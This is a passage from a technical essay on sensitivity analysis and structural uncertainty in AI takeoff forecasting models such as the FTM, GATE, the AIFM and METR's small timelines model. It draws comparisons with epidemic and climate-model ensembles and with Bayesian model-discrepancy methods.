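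Sobol indices still depend on the input ranges, as the last column of the table shows. They are also harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because there is no unique way to divide the shared variation among the inputs, and the first-order indices can add up to more than 1.

Variance is also a poor summary of an output with a threshold. If some runs reach infinite software efficiency and others stall, the variance is undefined. A few runs that last for decades can dominate it. In the FTM's 10,000 runs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years but the mean was 5.1. It is better to analyse the logarithm of the duration, or a yes-or-no question such as whether takeoff takes less than a year. For a yes-or-no question, the modeller can also split the runs by answer and look for inputs whose values differ between the two groups.

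### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR built a timelines model in February 2026 that is small enough to examine completely. Its equations are

dS/dt = [L / (1−f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

S and β mean the same as in the standard equation. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−f) of labour. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly progress responds to labour and compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.

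The parameter v sets the speed of automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f from 50% to 73%. Over Kwa's range for 1/v, this factor runs from 4.5 to 67. Raising f from 50% to 99% takes between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of research tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
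| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5–4.2 |
| Diminishing returns (β) | 0.3–1 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 0.12–0.35 |
| Human researchers | Doubling yearly until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold to 1.25-fold a year by 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. Kwa draws each uncertain input independently from its own triangular distribution, which peaks inside the range and falls to zero at the ends. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032. In most runs, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

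Kwa fixed one input at a series of values, sampled all the others each time, and recorded the median year of 99% automation. This avoids the main weakness of varying one input while holding the others at central values, and it is close to what a first-order Sobol index measures. Diminishing returns (β) and the slowness of automation (1/v) mattered most, but a β of 0.9 delayed the median only to 2034, and 1/v had to exceed 3.6 to delay it to 2036. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires high values of both.

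Labour's share had little effect. Kwa explains that automation multiplies labour while companies keep buying more compute, so both inputs grow quickly and their relative weights matter little. But this assumes that compute keeps growing. In a software intelligence explosion with fixed chips, labour's share helps determine whether progress accelerates at all. The result therefore applies only to the date of automation, which is all Kwa built the model to forecast.

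The independent draws are more of a problem for β, the input that Kwa found so influential. If researchers and compute have been growing at the rates Kwa assumes for the next few years, and the other inputs are at mid-range, the equation sustains fivefold growth in software efficiency only if β is about 0.5, or slightly higher if AI already speeds up research. A β of 1 would sustain only about 2.2-fold growth, and a β of 0.3 would sustain 15-fold. Draws with a high β therefore imply that software is currently improving unusually fast and will soon slow down. That could be true, but a modeller who doubts it should tie β to the observed growth rate, which would remove many of the latest dates.

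### One parameter in the AIFM

Kwa found that one of the AIFM's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could by itself move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A value below 1 gives a superexponential curve, and a value of exactly 1 gives an exponential one. With the value set to 1, the model's first version, from December 2025, gave an AC date of 2042.

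The effect is large because the required horizon is many doublings beyond anything METR has measured, and a small change in each doubling accumulates. Several curves fit the available data about equally well, so the forecaster's judgment about this one number can outweigh careful estimates of many others. The AIFM's developers did a basic sensitivity analysis and sensibly gave the most influential parameters the five main sliders on the model's website.

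Kwa responded by leaving out the time horizon. This makes the smaller model less sensitive, but part of that stability comes from equations that rule out superexponential growth in capability unless the inputs themselves grow superexponentially. Kwa describes this assumption as deliberately conservative. For a reader who thinks such growth is likely, the modest effects in Kwa's analysis are not evidence that the date is well known.

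The AI Futures Project kept the growth factor but reduced its influence by adding the uplift and revenue anchors. The factor now affects only the runs that use the time horizon, and the forecasters combine those runs with the others in a weighted mixture.

### The FTM's ranking and its surprises

For the FTM, Davidson varied each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked the most important ones for the length of takeoff:

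1. The training requirement for full automation.
2. The effective compute gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanied the FTM, calls this analysis superficial, although Epoch AI coded the model and ran the experiments. One reason, which an outside reviewer explained in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, is that changing a parameter on its own gives a misleading ranking if the parameter matters much more at some values of the others than at their defaults. The reviewer asked for the effect of each parameter, and of each pair, averaged over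 the possible values of all the others, and for the correlations across the Monte Carlo runs. Kwa's analysis averages the effects of single parameters, and Sobol indices would cover the pairs.

The FTM also responds strangely to some changes. Suppose a user thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training compute than Davidson thought but sees no reason to change the requirement for the easiest 20%. The user raises the full requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widens the gap from 10^4 to 10^7, which leaves the 20% requirement at 10^32. In the FTM, this lowers the requirement for the first 5% of tasks about twelvefold, even though the user changed their mind only about the hardest tasks. Investors in the model "wake up" to AI at 6% automation, so the surge in investment comes about two and a half years earlier.

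This happens because the FTM calculates the whole curve of compute requirements from the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements, and stretches the part below 20% in proportion. With the gap written as G, the code sets the 5% requirement to the 100% requirement divided by G^(9.5/7), so widening G lowers the requirements for early tasks. If the code instead sets the early requirements as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, the same change in beliefs has no effect on them.

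The choice of curve can also change the date of full automation. A user who believes that an algorithmic trick will turn AI that can do 20% of tasks into AI that can do everything would expect almost no gap. Full automation then comes a little over one year earlier with the original curve and 3.4 years earlier with the alternative one.

The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that a different curve would change its main conclusions somewhat. Davidson made the gap between 1% and 20% of tasks half as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, although his best guess was that the first gap was about equal to the second or larger. He chose the smaller value because a larger one would often have implied that existing AI could already do far more than 1% of tasks. He therefore chose the curve's shape partly to keep the model usable, and the Monte Carlo analysis did not vary it.

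Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff brings full automation earlier also comes from varying the gap between partial and full automation while holding everything else fixed. But the reasons for a slower takeoff may affect other inputs. If reorganising work around AI is hard, the gap may be wide, and AI may also be a poor substitute for researchers in the meantime and contribute less to its own improvement. Takeoff could then be slower and full automation later. The claim correctly describes the equations, but it holds in the world only if the causes of slow takeoff don't affect those other inputs.

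### Testing an epidemic model with 940 inputs

Epidemiology offers an example of a thorough analysis of a large model. CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates individual people and their contacts in homes, schools and workplaces. Its projections in March 2020 helped persuade the British government to suppress the virus. Computational scientists later tested how uncertainty in its inputs affected its forecasts of deaths.

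The code had 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19, such as settings for vaccination. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the team selected 60 for exploratory tests and kept 19 for the final analysis. Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 would have taken over a billion runs. Instead, the team started with a single value for each input and added more only where new runs differed most from what earlier runs had predicted. This took 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios.

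Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in cumulative deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the latent period (the time between infection and becoming infectious), the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before infected people isolated. Interactions between inputs accounted for 10–20% of the variance. The latent period mattered only at the start of the simulated epidemic, so a ranking of inputs made for one date would have been wrong for another.

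The team also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty by comparing the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for the outputs with the average for the inputs. The outputs' average ratio was about three times the inputs' in the scenario with stricter control and twice in the other. In the stricter scenario, the average forecast was almost double the 9,500 deaths that the code predicted with its default inputs, and the upper tail reached five or six times that number.

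A single run could therefore mislead officials. In the looser scenario, the default run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but under the same policy, deaths could reach that number in under 200 days when the inputs varied within reasonable ranges.

The amplification factor is useful for comparing runs of one model, but it depends on how the modeller writes the inputs. For the uplift calculation with the ranges above, it is 0.8 if the input is uplift minus 1 and 1.1 if the input is uplift itself, so the same equation seems to dampen uncertainty in the first case and amplify it in the second.

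This work did not make CovidSim's forecasts match events. The range of results covered the actual British death count poorly in both scenarios, and the simulated epidemic started too late. The analysis had fixed the reproduction number and the number of hospital admissions that triggered restrictions, treating both as part of the scenario. CovidSim's developers had not claimed that their settings would predict deaths months ahead. Their main message was that the country would need several restrictions at once. But the example shows that a careful analysis of 19 inputs can still miss the truth if the largest uncertainties lie in what it holds fixed.

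### Signs of a poor analysis

Some faults are visible without running the model:

- **Ranges chosen for convenience.** Even the CovidSim team set one range at 20% either side of the default and admitted that 15% would have been as reasonable. A modeller who does this for every input will find that the most influential ones are those the equations respond to most strongly, even if they are well measured. A range that stops just before a threshold, such as GATE's limit of −0.2 for ρ, hides the most important change.
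- **Only one output examined.** *Monte Carlo analysis*, the FTM's results page, gives twelve outputs. Five of them measure the length of takeoff in different ways, with medians from 2.1 years (for a tenfold instead of a twofold boost to cognitive output) to 4.3 (for research tasks going from 20% to 100% automated). An input can also push two outputs in opposite directions. A narrow gap shortens the FTM's takeoff but delays full automation, so calling a value "aggressive" means little unless the modeller says which output it refers to.
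- **A sensitive feature switched off.** The FTM's default settings left out the option of trading a smaller training run for longer thinking. Davidson estimated that including it would bring full automation forward by about five years. The outside reviewer thought the case for including it was strong, since developers would almost certainly make the trade.
- **Equations never varied.** Every run of a Monte Carlo analysis uses the same equations, so its range can't include the error from choosing the wrong ones. When the AIFM replaced its predecessor, the dates moved 3–5 years later, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to smaller assumed speed-ups of research before full coding automation. Sampling the old model's inputs more thoroughly would not have revealed this.

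## Separating model-form uncertainty from parameter uncertainty

To find out how much the choice of equations matters, a modeller has to run several models with different equations, each with its own distribution of parameter values. The modeller can then compare how much the results differ between models with how much they vary within each one.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a forecaster has several takeoff models and gives each a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. The variance of the combined forecast is then

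Var(Y) = Σ wₘ · Var(Y | m) + Σ wₘ · (μₘ − μ)²

where Y is the length of takeoff, wₘ is the weight of model m, μₘ is that model's mean forecast, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the average variance within the models, which comes from uncertainty about parameters. The second is the variance between their means, which comes from uncertainty about the equations. Its share of the total is the first-order Sobol index of the choice of model.

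If two equally weighted models have mean takeoffs of 3 and 7 years, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, the average variance within the models is 4. The combined mean is 5 years and each model's mean lies 2 years from it, so the variance between the models is also 4. Half of the total variance of 8 is therefore structural. Measuring every parameter perfectly would still leave at least that half. Learning which model is right would cut the standard deviation from 2.8 years to 2.

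A graph of the combined forecast can hide the disagreement. If both models have bell-shaped distributions, the mixture is a single flat-topped hump centred on five years, although neither model's distribution peaks there.

The structural share depends on the weights and on which models the forecaster has listed. In the table, every model has a standard deviation of 2 years, so the variance within models is always 4.

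| Models and weights | Mean forecast | Variance between models | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (50%), 7 years (50%) | 5.0 years | 4.0 | 50% |
| 3 years (75%), 7 years (25%) | 4.0 years | 3.0 | 43% |
| 3 years (90%), 7 years (10%) | 3.4 years | 1.4 | 26% |
| 3 years (two near-copies, 33% each), 7 years (33%) | 4.3 years | 3.6 | 47% |
| 3 years (45%), 7 years (45%), unlisted model with 5 years (10%) | 5.0 years | 3.6 | 47% |
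| 3 years (45%), 7 years (45%), unlisted model with 15 years (10%) | 6.0 years | 12.6 | 76% |

A model that nobody has written down gets a weight of zero, which is a strong assumption. An extra model hardly matters if its forecast falls between the others, but if its mean is 15 years, a weight of only 10% doubles the total variance. The forecaster cannot know which case applies without writing the model, so a structural share calculated from the listed models can be far too low.

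### An equation or a value

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires a rule for deciding what counts as a different model. One workable rule is that a change concerns a parameter if a user could make it by entering new numbers in the existing program, and structure if someone has to rewrite the code.

Some parameters, though, select between equations. The AI 2027 timelines model gave separate probabilities to an exponential and a superexponential curve for the time horizon. The AIFM covers both with one equation, in which the growth factor for doubling difficulty determines the curve. Treating the curves as two values of one parameter instead of two models would change the share of uncertainty counted as structural, but not the forecast.

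The choice of curve had a modest effect in the old model. With every other input at its median, the exponential curve gave September 2028 for the superhuman coder and the superexponential one gave January 2027. In the AIFM with Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to an exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When one number has this much influence and the curves differ so much in the long run, the modeller should report results for each curve separately, however the number is officially classified.

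### Replacing the AI 2027 model

The best documented change of structure in the field came in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AIFM. The group compared the two by running each with Lifland's median inputs. The date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, using the superexponential curve in the old model because the new model's median inputs also imply one. The AI Futures Project traced the five years to four changes:

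| Change | Delay | Class |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year | Parameter |
| Smaller speed-up from AI research assistance before the superhuman coder | about 2 years | Structure, including a coding error |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year | Parameter, or scenario |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | about 1 year | Structure |

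By this classification, three of the five years are structural. Experiment compute is the clearest case, because the old model treated research as a product of labour alone. No value of any input could have represented a shortage of chips.

The two years from automation are more debatable. Part of the change was adding diminishing returns. In the old timelines model, AI that doubled the pace of software research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. In the standard equation, a permanent doubling of research effort raises that growth rate only temporarily, leaving software efficiency about 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been (2.3 times with r = 1.2).

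For a forecaster deciding whether to trust a Monte Carlo range, this change is structural, although a critic could call it a parameter change because the old model was the standard equation with β set to zero. The old program had no β to vary, and the forecasters had not realised that they were assuming it was zero.

The rest of the two years came from how the old model interpolated the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. It assumed that AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. The AIFM gives much lower values in between. A bug in the old code caused about half of this difference, which is less than one of the two years. The bug was neither a wrong parameter value nor a deliberate choice of equation.

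The slower growth of compute and staff counts as a parameter change because a user can replace one projected series with another. It could also count as scenario uncertainty, since companies and investors decide how many chips to buy. The first item clearly concerns parameters, but 0.6 of its one year came from measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old median inputs implied. Such a miss may mean that the curve was wrong, not just its starting values.

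The structural part could therefore be anywhere from one to four years, depending on how one classifies the arguable cases. These figures are also rough, because in a nonlinear model the size of each effect depends on the order in which the modeller makes the changes.

### Measuring the gap between the two models

If the two models have equal weights, a five-year gap between them gives a between-model standard deviation of 2.5 years. That could look negligible in the variance split, because a few very late runs make the variance within the AIFM very large. With Lifland's inputs, its 90th percentile for the Automated Coder was 2062, more than 30 years after its median. If the standard deviation within each model were 15 years, the structural share of the variance would be under 3%.

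But the gap matters a lot to anyone planning for the next few years. Under the AIFM, the superhuman coder had only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date, compared with 50% under the old model. For the yes-or-no question of whether it arrives by then, the same formula gives a structural share of 20%. Together, the two probabilities are more informative than either share.

The comparison also has to use the same statistic for both models. Some newspapers compared the year the forecasters had considered most likely in April 2025 with the date the AIFM gives when every input is at its median, so part of the change they reported came from switching statistics. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that a run with median inputs can give a date far from the median of the simulations, and that the most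 likely year can differ from both.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland's dates were already later than the old model's because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was wrong or incomplete.

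### From r to research taste

The same replacement changed the takeoff forecast. For the period after the superhuman coder, the old model listed a series of milestones, estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next, and shortened those times by the speed-up from AI. It inferred r from one of these guesses, the time humans would need to get from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The values it used were 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. With chips fixed, the length of each doubling of the speed-up relative to the last is

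b = 2^(1/r − 1)

which gives 0.64 and 0.78, or about 0.7. Progress therefore accelerated strongly.

The AIFM replaces r with an account of research taste. It defines research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Each standard deviation of human skill multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the model extends that relationship far above the human range. AI moves up this scale as effective compute grows.

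Consider what happens once AI does all the research, if only taste improves while coding ability and chips stay the same. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, it is proportional to S^m, so research effort is too. The standard equation then gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste needs 1/m doublings of S, so each takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. Lifland's median values were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, so taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before.

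The AIFM's 1.2 implies slowing, whereas Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 implies acceleration. Of the AIFM's simulations with Lifland's inputs, 38% had a ratio below 1, and 17% accelerated at least as sharply as the old model. The latter share was 35% among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027.

The two formulas for b are identical if r equals m/β, which is 0.79 at Lifland's medians, so a user of the old model could have reproduced the slowing by entering a lower r. By the rule above, this part of the change is a change in a parameter, although the new framework uses different evidence to set it. The group attributes most of the difference to how fast AI's taste improves, which it estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various measures.

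Structurally, the AIFM differs from the old model in letting the supply of chips grow during takeoff instead of holding it fixed. This makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A run in which progress from taste alone would stall can still reach superintelligence because new chips keep arriving, and the median run takes about five years to get there from the Automated Coder. Comparing only the values of b therefore exaggerates how much slower the AIFM is.

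Small changes in the taste inputs can reverse the median result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste led Lifland to raise the rate at which AI gains taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of the best human researchers from 3.7 to 4. With β and everything else at the December values, those changes lower the ratio from 1.2 to about 1.07. Halstead's medians of 2.69 and 4.35 give about 0.92, and Kokotajlo's 3 and 4 give about 0.89. The three forecasters use the same equations but disagree about whether taste alone makes progress accelerate.

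The form of the equations is also uncertain. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa doubted that taste keeps rising exponentially with standard deviations of human skill. If it does, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, a level no human has ever reached, would have ideas about 50 times as good. The developers pointed to a survey with 12 responses, which found a roughly exponential relationship between the median and the best researchers. The survey is weak evidence within the human range and no evidence beyond it. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a forum post, argues that taste must be far from any limit because tiny differences between human brains produce huge differences in taste. This suggests that taste can keep rising for some distance beyond the human range, but not that it rises at the same rate.

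Kwa also questioned the model's method of averaging the taste of all the remaining researchers, with AI replacing anyone it surpasses. The best few people in a company set the direction for everyone, so they probably contribute more than an average reflects. The developers had planned to try another method but ran out of time.

Another structural change to the AIFM, in August 2026, added the time needed to retrain an AI with improved algorithms. Simulating the training runs explicitly made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. This fits the proof in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that even a short fixed delay prevents infinite growth in finite time.

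A forecaster who is unsure whether to use research taste or r can run both models. Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives a 58% chance of acceleration with fixed chips, and the AIFM's December version gives 38% from taste alone. The two conditions differ slightly, because only Davidson and Houlden include gains from running more and faster copies. With equal weights, the combined chance is 48%, and only 4% of the variance is structural. This share is small because the outcome is already very uncertain within each model, so switching between them adds little variance. Measuring taste or r would narrow this forecast more than settling which framework is right.

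### How climate scientists divide uncertainty

Climate scientists have divided up uncertainty like this for much longer. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 global climate models, each run under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 temperature projections and split the variance into three parts:

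- **Natural variability** is the scatter around the smooth curves, caused by fluctuations that would occur without any human influence.
- **Model uncertainty** is the variance between models under the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios.
- **Scenario uncertainty** is the variance between the three scenarios after averaging over the models.

The shares change with the length of the forecast. For the next decade, natural variability accounted for 40–60% of the total in most regions. Four decades ahead, differences between models dominated almost everywhere. Nine decades ahead, emissions were the largest source over much of the globe, though models still disagreed more about high latitudes.

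Takeoff forecasts could use the same display, with one set of shares for each year after automation begins. The scenario share would probably grow much sooner than it does in climate forecasts, because emissions take decades to have their full effect. A limit on new chips would slow research within a year or two, and the AI Futures Project simulates training runs partly to estimate the effect of such limits.

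Forecasters also have to state the scenario clearly. The AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, they have all forecast what happens if progress is as fast as technically feasible. Some of the disagreement between their earlier forecasts may therefore have arisen because they were forecasting different scenarios.

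Hawkins and Sutton's model uncertainty includes some parameter uncertainty, because the climate models differ in their parameter values as well as their equations. Each model ran with only one set of values, so to separate the two sources, a modeller also has to vary the parameters within each model, as in the variance split.

Hawkins and Sutton weighted the models by how well they reproduced the warming observed up to 2000. Takeoff models have no comparable record, so their weights must come mostly from judgment. Even with that record, Hawkins and Sutton called their set of models an "ensemble of opportunity", chosen for the availability of data, and thought their uncertainty estimates were probably lower limits. They also warned that the spread between models is not the same as forecast error.

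### Six economic models of climate change

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues came closer to separating parameter uncertainty from uncertainty about the equations. They compared six models that link the economy to the climate, using the same probability distributions in each for population growth, productivity growth, and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide).

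Some of the models were too slow to run thousands of times on random inputs. Each modelling team therefore ran its model on a grid of input values, and the researchers fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results. They then drew a million random values for each input and put them through the six formulas.

Median warming by 2100 ranged from 3.6 to 4.2 °C across the models, while the standard deviation within a model averaged about 0.9 °C. Even if half the models were at each end of that range, differences between them would account for only about a tenth of the total variance. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that parameter uncertainty mattered more than model structure.

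That conclusion depends on which output is considered. The models disagreed much more about extreme warming, with the 99th percentile ranging from 5.6 to 7.2 °C. They also disagreed about the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one additional ton of carbon dioxide. Only three of the models estimate it, and FUND's figures were about a tenth of the other two's because it uses a different damage equation. If the other two had the same mean, the reported averages imply that model structure accounted for roughly half the variance in these estimates.

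The comparison also covered only three parameters and only the models whose developers agreed to take part. Nearly all the models started from a climate sensitivity close to 3 °C, which helps explain why their central forecasts were so similar. Takeoff modellers have not agreed on a central value for r or the elasticity of substitution. The climate result therefore gives little reason to expect parameters to matter more than equations in takeoff models.

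### Models that share a mistake

The spread of forecasts in an ensemble reflects only the errors that differ between its models. Suppose each takeoff model's error is the sum of a shared part, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and an independent part, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The forecasts will have a standard deviation of about 2 years across the ensemble, because the shared part shifts them all equally, but each model's error has a standard deviation of 3.6 years.

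Adding models barely improves the accuracy of their average when they share an error. With three models, a forecaster who assumed that the errors were independent would think the average accurate to about 1.2 years. Its actual error is 3.2 years, and using a hundred models would reduce that only to 3. The size of the shared error cannot be estimated from the differences between the models, because it shifts them all equally, so forecasters have to look at how the models were built.

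Economic models of climate change show the problem. Cooke (2012) points out that most of them use the same type of differential equation for economic growth, and argues that this equation is implausible over the periods the models cover. If so, those models can agree closely while all making the same error about growth.

The three large takeoff models also build on common earlier work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* credits Cotra's biological anchors and earlier economic models of automation, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Epoch AI, which coded the FTM, later built GATE. The AI Futures Project says its own model follows these predecessors in projecting the growth of training compute. The table compares the main parts of the three models.

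| Part | FTM | GATE | AIFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI capability | Effective compute | Effective compute | Effective compute |
| Software progress | Research equation with diminishing returns | The same | The same, with research taste added |
| Automation | More effective compute automates more tasks | The same | The same, for coding |
| Combining tasks | CES | CES | CES |
| Compute needed for automation | Biological anchors | Biological anchors | Trends in time horizon, coding uplift and revenue |
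| Supply of chips | Responds to progress in AI | Chosen by a planner | Projected in advance |

The three models share the first four rows and differ in the last two, so comparing them can show how much the supply of chips and the evidence for the compute requirement matter. All three assume that effective compute is a good measure of capability, so comparing them cannot test that assumption.

Developers of two of the models have doubts about that assumption. *GATE* notes that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and ignores how an improvement's value may change with scale. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". If they are right, all three models could be wrong in the same direction.

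The CES treatment of tasks is a similar case. Halstead calls it standard in economics but "not necessarily good" for AI coding, and thinks a model of how people delegate work to AI and review the results would be more accurate. The group did not develop one in time for the launch. Building one would test the shared CES assumption, which adding another CES model with different parameter values could not do.

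GATE with median inputs gives 2034 for AI that can do almost everything a person can, and the FTM with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. These similar dates are only slightly stronger evidence than one model's date would be, because both models use biological anchors and convert research into effective compute in much the same way.

The AIFM's weighted mixture of its three anchors is only a partial ensemble, because every run uses the same research equations. The anchors give similar dates, so the variance between them is a small share of the total, but that share reflects only the structural uncertainty in the choice of anchor.

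### Building a more varied ensemble

A forecaster can reduce double-counting of related models by weighting families of models first and then dividing each family's weight among its members. In the first table, adding a near-copy of the 3-year model moved the mean from 5 to 4.3 years without any new evidence. If the two copies had shared one weight, the mean would have stayed at 5. METR's eight-parameter model belongs in the AIFM's family because Kwa derived it from the AIFM. Comparing the two is a useful check on whether the AIFM's extra detail matters, but a poor check on the assumptions they share.

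A new model adds most to an ensemble when it changes an assumption that the existing models share. Tadepalli's model, which separates making AI cheaper from making it more capable, replaces the assumption that more researchers can substitute for more talented ones. Adding it would be more informative than adding another version of the standard equation.

Modellers should then harmonise the inputs, as Gillingham and colleagues did. The FTM, GATE and the AIFM would need the same distributions for quantities such as the current growth of software efficiency and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and the same milestones for the start and end of takeoff. Otherwise some of the variance between models would come from differences in the inputs and milestones their developers chose.

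Replacing each model with a fitted formula would need more care for takeoff. The shortcut worked in the climate study because the models responded smoothly to all three inputs, and the quadratic formula explained over 99.5% of the variation in temperature. It worked less well in the tails. The original grid covered productivity growth only up to the 83rd percentile of the distribution the team later chose, and for climate damages in the FUND model, the shortcut misjudged the standard deviation by 44%. A takeoff model can change from fizzling out to accelerating when r passes 1 or ρ approaches zero, and a single smooth formula would blur that change. A modeller should fit separate formulas on each side of the threshold, or run the full model when it is fast enough, as the AIFM is.

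## Allowing for what the model leaves out

Comparing models cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Statisticians allow for such errors by adding a term to their equations for *model discrepancy*, the gap between reality and a model run at its best parameter values. Climate scientists and takeoff forecasters mostly allow for this gap less formally, by adjusting a model's results with evidence and judgment from outside the model.

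### The discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, objected to the usual practice of adjusting a model's parameters until it fits the data and then trusting the fitted model. They proposed writing each observation as a sum of three parts:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the observation, and x stands for the conditions at the time, such as the number of researchers and chips. η(x, θ) is the model's output with its parameters set to their best values θ, δ(x) is the discrepancy under those conditions, and ε is measurement error. One of their examples used measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

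For a takeoff model, z might be the measured software efficiency in some year, with ε as the measurement error and δ as the error from everything missing from the equations, such as better training data. Averaging many observations reduces ε but not δ.

The term matters more for physical parameters, which are supposed to have a true value outside the model, than for tuning parameters, which only have to make the model fit. The multipliers that Epoch AI solved for in GATE are tuning parameters. The exponents λ and β are meant to be physical, because modellers estimate them from human research and then use them to describe research by AI.

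### A machine without friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, used a simple example to study the effects of ignoring discrepancy. A machine turns effort x into work, and the model assumes that work equals βx. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the machine's actual work to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). This loss is close to zero at low effort and 17% at an effort of 4.

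*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the results of fitting the frictionless model to noisy data with efforts between 0.1 and 4. The last column, calculated from those results, is the distance between the estimate and the true value.

| Observations | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
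| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

More data makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Fitting finds the straight line that best approximates the curve, and that line depends on where the data lie. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.605 if the data lie between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 if they lie between 2 and 6.

Modellers can get an easy warning of a missing term by refitting the model to a different part of the record, because a physical parameter should not change when they do. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell by about 40% when they used only the years from 2020 onwards. That could be noise in a small dataset, but a missing term would also produce a change like this.

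A better estimate of the parameter doesn't necessarily improve the forecast either. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work, while the frictionless model predicts 3.4 with the fitted value of β and 3.9 with the true one. The fitted value gives a better forecast because it partly accounts for the friction. Similarly, measuring r perfectly could make a takeoff model's forecasts worse if the model left out a bottleneck that the old, biased estimate had partly allowed for.

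O'Hagan's other example is closer to forecasting a takeoff from its early stages. An object heats up in a hot medium and later cools as the medium cools. The model has the right general shape but the wrong formula for the cooling. Fitted to 91 observations from the early heating, it puts the peak at time 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.47, when the true peak is at 2.24. It also overstates the peak temperature by 60%. Fitting to data that include the peak brings the estimate to 2.52, but the standard deviation falls to 0.04, so the true value is more standard deviations from the estimate than before.

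### Prior knowledge of the gap

Adding δ to the machine's equation requires an assumption about the shape of δ. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, which here initially treats the gap as equally likely to be positive or negative. With δ included, the range for β is much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more data, but the estimate of β still misses 0.65, and predictions far beyond the data remain unreliable.

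The reason is an identifiability problem. For any value of θ whatsoever, a modeller can set

δ(x) = reality(x) − η(x, θ)

and match reality perfectly. Unlimited data would determine the sum of the model and the gap without showing how to divide it between them. A record of software progress could fit r = 0.8 with one discrepancy curve and r = 1.5 with another.

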